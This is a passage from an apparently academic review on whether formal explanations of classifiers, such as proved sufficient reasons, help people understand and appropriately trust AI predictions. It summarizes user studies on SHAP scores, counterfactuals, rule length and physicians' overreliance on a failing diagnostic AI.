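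Sufficient reasons can lead readers to a similar mistake. In the running example, an operator who learns that x₁ = 0 and x₄ = 1 guarantee class 1 may infer that changing either value would lead to class 0. Changing x₄ does, but changing x₁ gives (1, 0, 1, 1), which is still in class 1. The sufficient reason does not show this difference between the two features, and proving it correct does not prevent the wrong inference.

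In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) examined how such mistakes arise. They interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about Alex, an applicant who wanted a higher credit card limit and received a score of 31 from a neural network. The participants looked at three explanations, one at a time. SHAP scores showed how much each feature had contributed, a counterfactual showed what would have to change, and a set of curves showed how Alex's score would vary with each feature. The researchers then asked which features mattered most, whether a feature had helped or hurt, what would happen if it increased, and how Alex could reach a score of 50. No single explanation was enough to answer all four questions.

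When the answer was missing, participants rarely noticed. Instead they made an assumption about how the explanation worked and derived an answer from it:

- All nine ranked the features by the shape or steepness of the curves, which do not measure importance for the current score.
- Seven assumed that the features in the counterfactual were the most important ones.
- Four used the SHAP scores to infer what would happen if a feature's value changed.
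- All nine assumed that the curves for Alex would also hold for other applicants.

Assumptions like the last one make local guarantees risky in practice. An operator who treats Alex's curves as a general rule might well also apply a distance-restricted explanation to applicants outside its radius.

The participants then saw all three explanations together, which between them answered every question. Most kept relying on the one they liked best. They used the others to confirm what they already believed, or ignored them when they did not fit those beliefs. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation did not reliably help either, because it never told people why the earlier explanation could not answer their question. After reading the SHAP scores, one participant still insisted on getting the ranking from the curves.

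Nine interviews without a comparison group are weak evidence, but they suggest that showing the operator a second or third sufficient reason may not remedy the problem of there being so many. An operator who has misread the first reason may misread the others in the same way.

The chatbot's failure led Xuan and colleagues to run an online experiment with 316 people. One group saw an explanation with a brief note on what it showed. A second group could also question a chatbot, which told them when a question went beyond the explanation and why. For a third group, the chatbot did this and then provided another explanation that contained the answer. Everyone was then tested on two new applicants without the chatbot. Of the ten questions, six had the correct answer "cannot tell from this explanation". These are the shares of correct answers:

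| Explanation and type of question | Explanation only | Limits stated | Limits stated, then another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP scores, answerable | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| SHAP scores, not answerable | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves, not answerable | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

Stating the limits helped, and adding another explanation afterwards helped more. The chatbot groups spent five or six minutes longer on the study, so some of the gain may come from practice. They had also heard many times that an explanation could not answer a question, which may have encouraged them to choose "cannot tell". This encouragement cannot account for the whole gain, because they also did better on the questions that the explanation did answer. Even the best group got more than a third of the unanswerable questions wrong.

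The online experiment did not test giving people an extra explanation without a statement of limits, so the finding that extra explanations alone do not help comes from the interviews.

Formal explanations have an advantage here, because their limits are exact. An interface can state in two sentences that every applicant with these values gets the same answer, and that this does not show what would happen if the values changed. But companies may be reluctant to state the limits. Participants who learned the limits of the SHAP scores rated the scores as less detailed than did participants who saw only the scores.

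### Rules, weights and length

A sufficient reason is a rule, so it also matters how well people can use rules. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared small decision trees with lists of weights that the reader multiplies by the feature values and adds up. Both kinds of explanation approximated a neural network, which classified either wines by quality or mushrooms by edibility. The 340 participants first predicted the network's answers, sometimes with the explanation in view and sometimes from memory. They then tried to change its answer by altering one feature.

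Rules worked well as long as people could see them. With the tree in view, participants correctly predicted 78.7 percent of the answers for mushrooms and 74.8 percent for wines. From memory, they predicted 63.9 percent for each. In preliminary interviews with 24 students, those who tried to recall a tree sometimes remembered the wrong feature or threshold. Hiding the weights made no significant difference, apparently because people could remember roughly which features counted for and against a class.

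Neither format was better overall. With the explanation in view, people scored 78.7 percent on mushrooms using rules and 65.6 percent using weights. Weights were better for wines when people worked from memory, at 72.3 percent against 63.9 percent for rules. Bin Rawshan and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the data, because the mushroom features combine in ways that a weighted sum captures poorly. The earlier comparisons they review also had mixed results. One found that rules from Anchors helped people predict a model's answers with less effort, while another found LIME more helpful than rules.

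The participants also made mistakes in applying the tree, even with it in front of them. A proof that an explanation is correct does not prevent such mistakes. The trees agreed with the network in 90 percent of the cases, so anyone who followed them without error would have scored 90 percent. The participants scored 11 to 15 points lower, even though the researchers had excluded 300 other people who failed a comprehension check.

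Changing the network's answer was harder still. For wines, people succeeded in 26.8 percent of attempts with rules and 43.6 percent with weights, but for mushrooms the difference was not significant. This fits the formal distinction between sufficient reasons, which explain what leads to an answer, and contrastive explanations, which explain how to change it.

The trees described the whole model, whereas a sufficient reason is a single rule for a single case, with fewer conditions to follow. Rules did best when they were on the screen, and an operator will normally have the reason there. However, participants saw the same tree in many trials and could learn it, while an operator would get a new reason for every case.

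Length is the more obvious problem, since a sufficient reason for a random forest can list 36 features. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured how length affects readers. They wrote sets of rules about which foods or medicines suited various aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to work out a suitable recommendation, check a given one, or decide whether it would still be right if the alien's circumstances changed. Each set of rules had 2, 5 or 10 lines, and some lines defined new concepts that other lines used.

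Each additional line added about a second to the time people needed, although this effect was statistically clear in only one of the two settings. Each new concept added about six seconds. Surprisingly, people were 8 to 13 seconds slower when a concept had a name and a separate definition than when the rule spelled it out each time. Introducing concepts to shorten a long explanation may therefore slow readers down.

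None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy, which suggests that careful readers can cope with longer rules if they have time. But the participants were unusually careful. Lage and colleagues told them to put accuracy before speed, and analyzed only 367 of the 900 recruits, mainly because many of the others had failed the practice questions. The participants also didn't have to read 36 conditions or judge whether any of them made sense, both of which a doctor has to do when she compares a reason with what she knows about the patient.

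Readers do not necessarily want the shortest explanation either. In *Generating Simple, Conservative and Unifying Explanations for Logistic Regression Models* (Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues, 2024), 40 people imagined running a car dealership and rated three explanations of a classifier that judged cars acceptable or unacceptable. The shortest gave only the most influential features, such as "a seating capacity of four and a medium safety rating". The second also named a feature that counted against the prediction and a change that would reverse it. The third added how many similar cars got the same prediction, for instance 85 out of 100. These are the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7:

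| Statement | Short reason | With a counterfactual | With the share of similar cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is complete | 3.71 | 5.02 | 4.78 |
| It helps me understand the AI | 4.43 | 5.64 | 5.58 |
| It makes me want to act on the prediction | 5.13 | 5.55 | 5.59 |
| I like it | 3.40 | 5.21 | 5.18 |

Participants rated both longer versions significantly higher than the short reason on all four points. They also rated explanations as less complete when a feature they had expected was left out. At least three quarters of participants missed the price when it was absent, even though it had little influence on the prediction. A sufficient reason omits superfluous features by design, so readers may object to the property that the proof guarantees.

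The short reasons are not guaranteed to be sufficient, though they look like sufficient reasons. The figure of 85 out of 100 shows that seating capacity and safety rating do not guarantee the prediction. According to the published coefficients, the classifier starts at −1.67, adds a number for each of the car's six feature values, and accepts the car if the total is positive. For this car the total is 0.63. Changing any single feature to its worst value lowers the total by at least 0.66, which reverses the prediction. Every feature is therefore necessary, and the only sufficient reason lists all six, which repeats the description of the car. Changing the price lowers the total only to −0.03, so rounding in the published coefficients could affect this result.

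The study by Maruf and colleagues measured people's opinions of the explanations but not how well they performed with them. In the heatmap experiment, ratings were only weakly related to how well people could predict the AI, except when the heatmap was fully correct. High ratings for the longer explanations are therefore a reason to test whether they help dealers make better decisions, but not evidence that they do.

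### Whether explanations improve decisions

Understanding a classifier is useful to an operator only if it leads to better decisions, and the evidence that it does is mixed. Baer and colleagues cite several studies in which explanations made people rely more on an AI whether or not it was right, and others in which explanations reduced overreliance. A 2015 study of clinical decision support, which Lage and colleagues summarize, found that very detailed explanations increased both trust and overreliance, while short explanations or none prevented overreliance but reduced trust.

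In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) asked 236 people to estimate house prices with the help of an AI. Some saw only its prediction, while others also saw feature scores, a counterfactual with exact values, or a counterfactual with ranges of values. Only the people who saw ranges came significantly closer to the true price than those who saw no explanation.

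Röber and colleagues go too far in calling ranges clearly superior, because the differences between the three kinds of explanation were not significant. The benefit also disappeared in the next part, where participants saw only the description of a house and had to estimate both its price and the AI's prediction. The ranges had helped participants use a prediction they could see, without teaching them how the AI worked.

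In the last part, participants chose for each house whether to rely on the AI or on themselves. Those who had seen ranges chose the AI more often than those who had seen no explanations, though not when some of the house's features were hidden. Relying on the AI was a good choice on average, because participants made larger errors than it did. But the increase in reliance was not evidence of appropriate trust, because the same increase would have done harm if the AI had been less accurate than the participants.

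The result is encouraging for inflated explanations and other formal methods that give ranges instead of single values. But the benefit may not carry over to them, because their ranges describe what keeps a prediction the same, whereas a counterfactual describes what changes it.

Most of these participants were members of the public who had nothing at stake. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, studied 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students. Each listened to 40 heartbeat recordings and classified them as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in tests, then made it steadily worse. It correctly classified nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that, and none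 of the last ten.

The physicians' accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. They were less accurate than the AI when it worked well, and less accurate than physicians working without it once it began to fail. Because the AI was wrong about every recording in the last block, the physicians must have agreed with it 42 percent of the time. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, though 18 said so when the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed. The average trust rating fell only from 3.40 to 3.03.

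Half of the physicians had to give their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's advice. This technique is meant to keep people thinking for themselves, but it did not help. In the last block, this group was right 52 percent of the time after seeing the advice, compared with 65 percent for the physicians who saw the advice first. Physicians who diagnosed first had often diagnosed a recording correctly and then changed their minds. Their confidence in their own judgment had dropped even though their unaided accuracy had not.

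Trained listeners in this experiment often followed the AI's advice even though it contradicted what they had just heard, which shows how much an explanation would have to achieve. The AI gave no reasons, so the experiment does not show that explanations fail. Schlicker and colleagues suggest explanations or signs of uncertainty as possible remedies.

In the last block, the researchers combined the sound of one recording with the image of another. A proof would not have warned participants about the mismatch. If a fault in a real hospital sent the classifier another patient's recording, a program could still compute a valid sufficient reason for the prediction, but it would apply to the other patient. A physician might notice that the stated reason did not match the heartbeat, but nobody has tested this. Schlicker and colleagues think that hospitals and developers are better placed to detect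 such faults because they can monitor many cases at once.

The experiment also casts doubt on accuracy figures as a guide for operators, since the 96 percent figure may have led physicians to question themselves instead of the AI. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of telling people how well an AI performs, in a study with 272 participants. It similarly found that stating the AI's overall accuracy did not improve decisions. Information on how the AI had performed in earlier, similar cases did improve them, especially when the AI was confident but wrong. Participants given this information did not feel that they understood the system any better.

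Operators cannot tell from a classifier's overall accuracy which predictions to trust. Its accuracy on similar cases can help, and a sufficient reason could help define which cases are similar. For example, a hospital could count how often the classifier was right about past patients who matched the reason. This would work best for broad reasons, since a reason with many exact measurements may match no past patients.

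### The missing test

A rule that a solver has proved looks the same to readers as one that happens to be correct, unless the interface shows the difference. How people use correct explanations in other experiments is therefore a reasonable guide to how they would use proved ones in the same format. The tendency to read too much into an explanation is especially likely to apply to proved explanations too, because it came from what people wanted to know and appeared with every kind of explanation the researchers tried.

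The size of the effects is less certain to carry over. Sufficient reasons consist of exact values and cover a definite set of inputs, which may make them easier to use correctly than heatmaps or SHAP scores, but they can also be much longer than the explanations in these studies. Most participants were also laypeople recruited online, while operators may have years of experience with the kind of case they judge.

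An experiment could settle the matter by giving one group of doctors a classifier's prediction alone, a second group the prediction with a rule from Anchors, and a third the prediction with a proved sufficient reason. The explanations would have to look alike and be similar in length. Comparing the first group with the other two would show the effect of having any reason, and comparing the second with the third would show what the proof adds. Researchers could tell only some of the third group that their explanation was proved, because the word "proved" might increase trust even in wrong predictions.

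To test whether proved explanations make doctors' trust appropriate, researchers would need a classifier that makes mistakes, and they would have to count separately how often doctors followed its right and wrong predictions. If the explanations made doctors follow both more often, that would be evidence that they increase trust, but not that they make it appropriate. Some doctors should also know a relevant fact that the classifier lacks, such as the patient's earlier operation.

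Such an experiment would need many doctors if the heuristic rules were nearly right. In the heatmap study, scores differed by 6.6 points between 85 and 100 percent correctness. With the same spread of scores, an experiment would need about 125 people per group to have the usual 80 percent probability of detecting a difference of that size, compared with the 24 physicians per group in the study of heart sounds.
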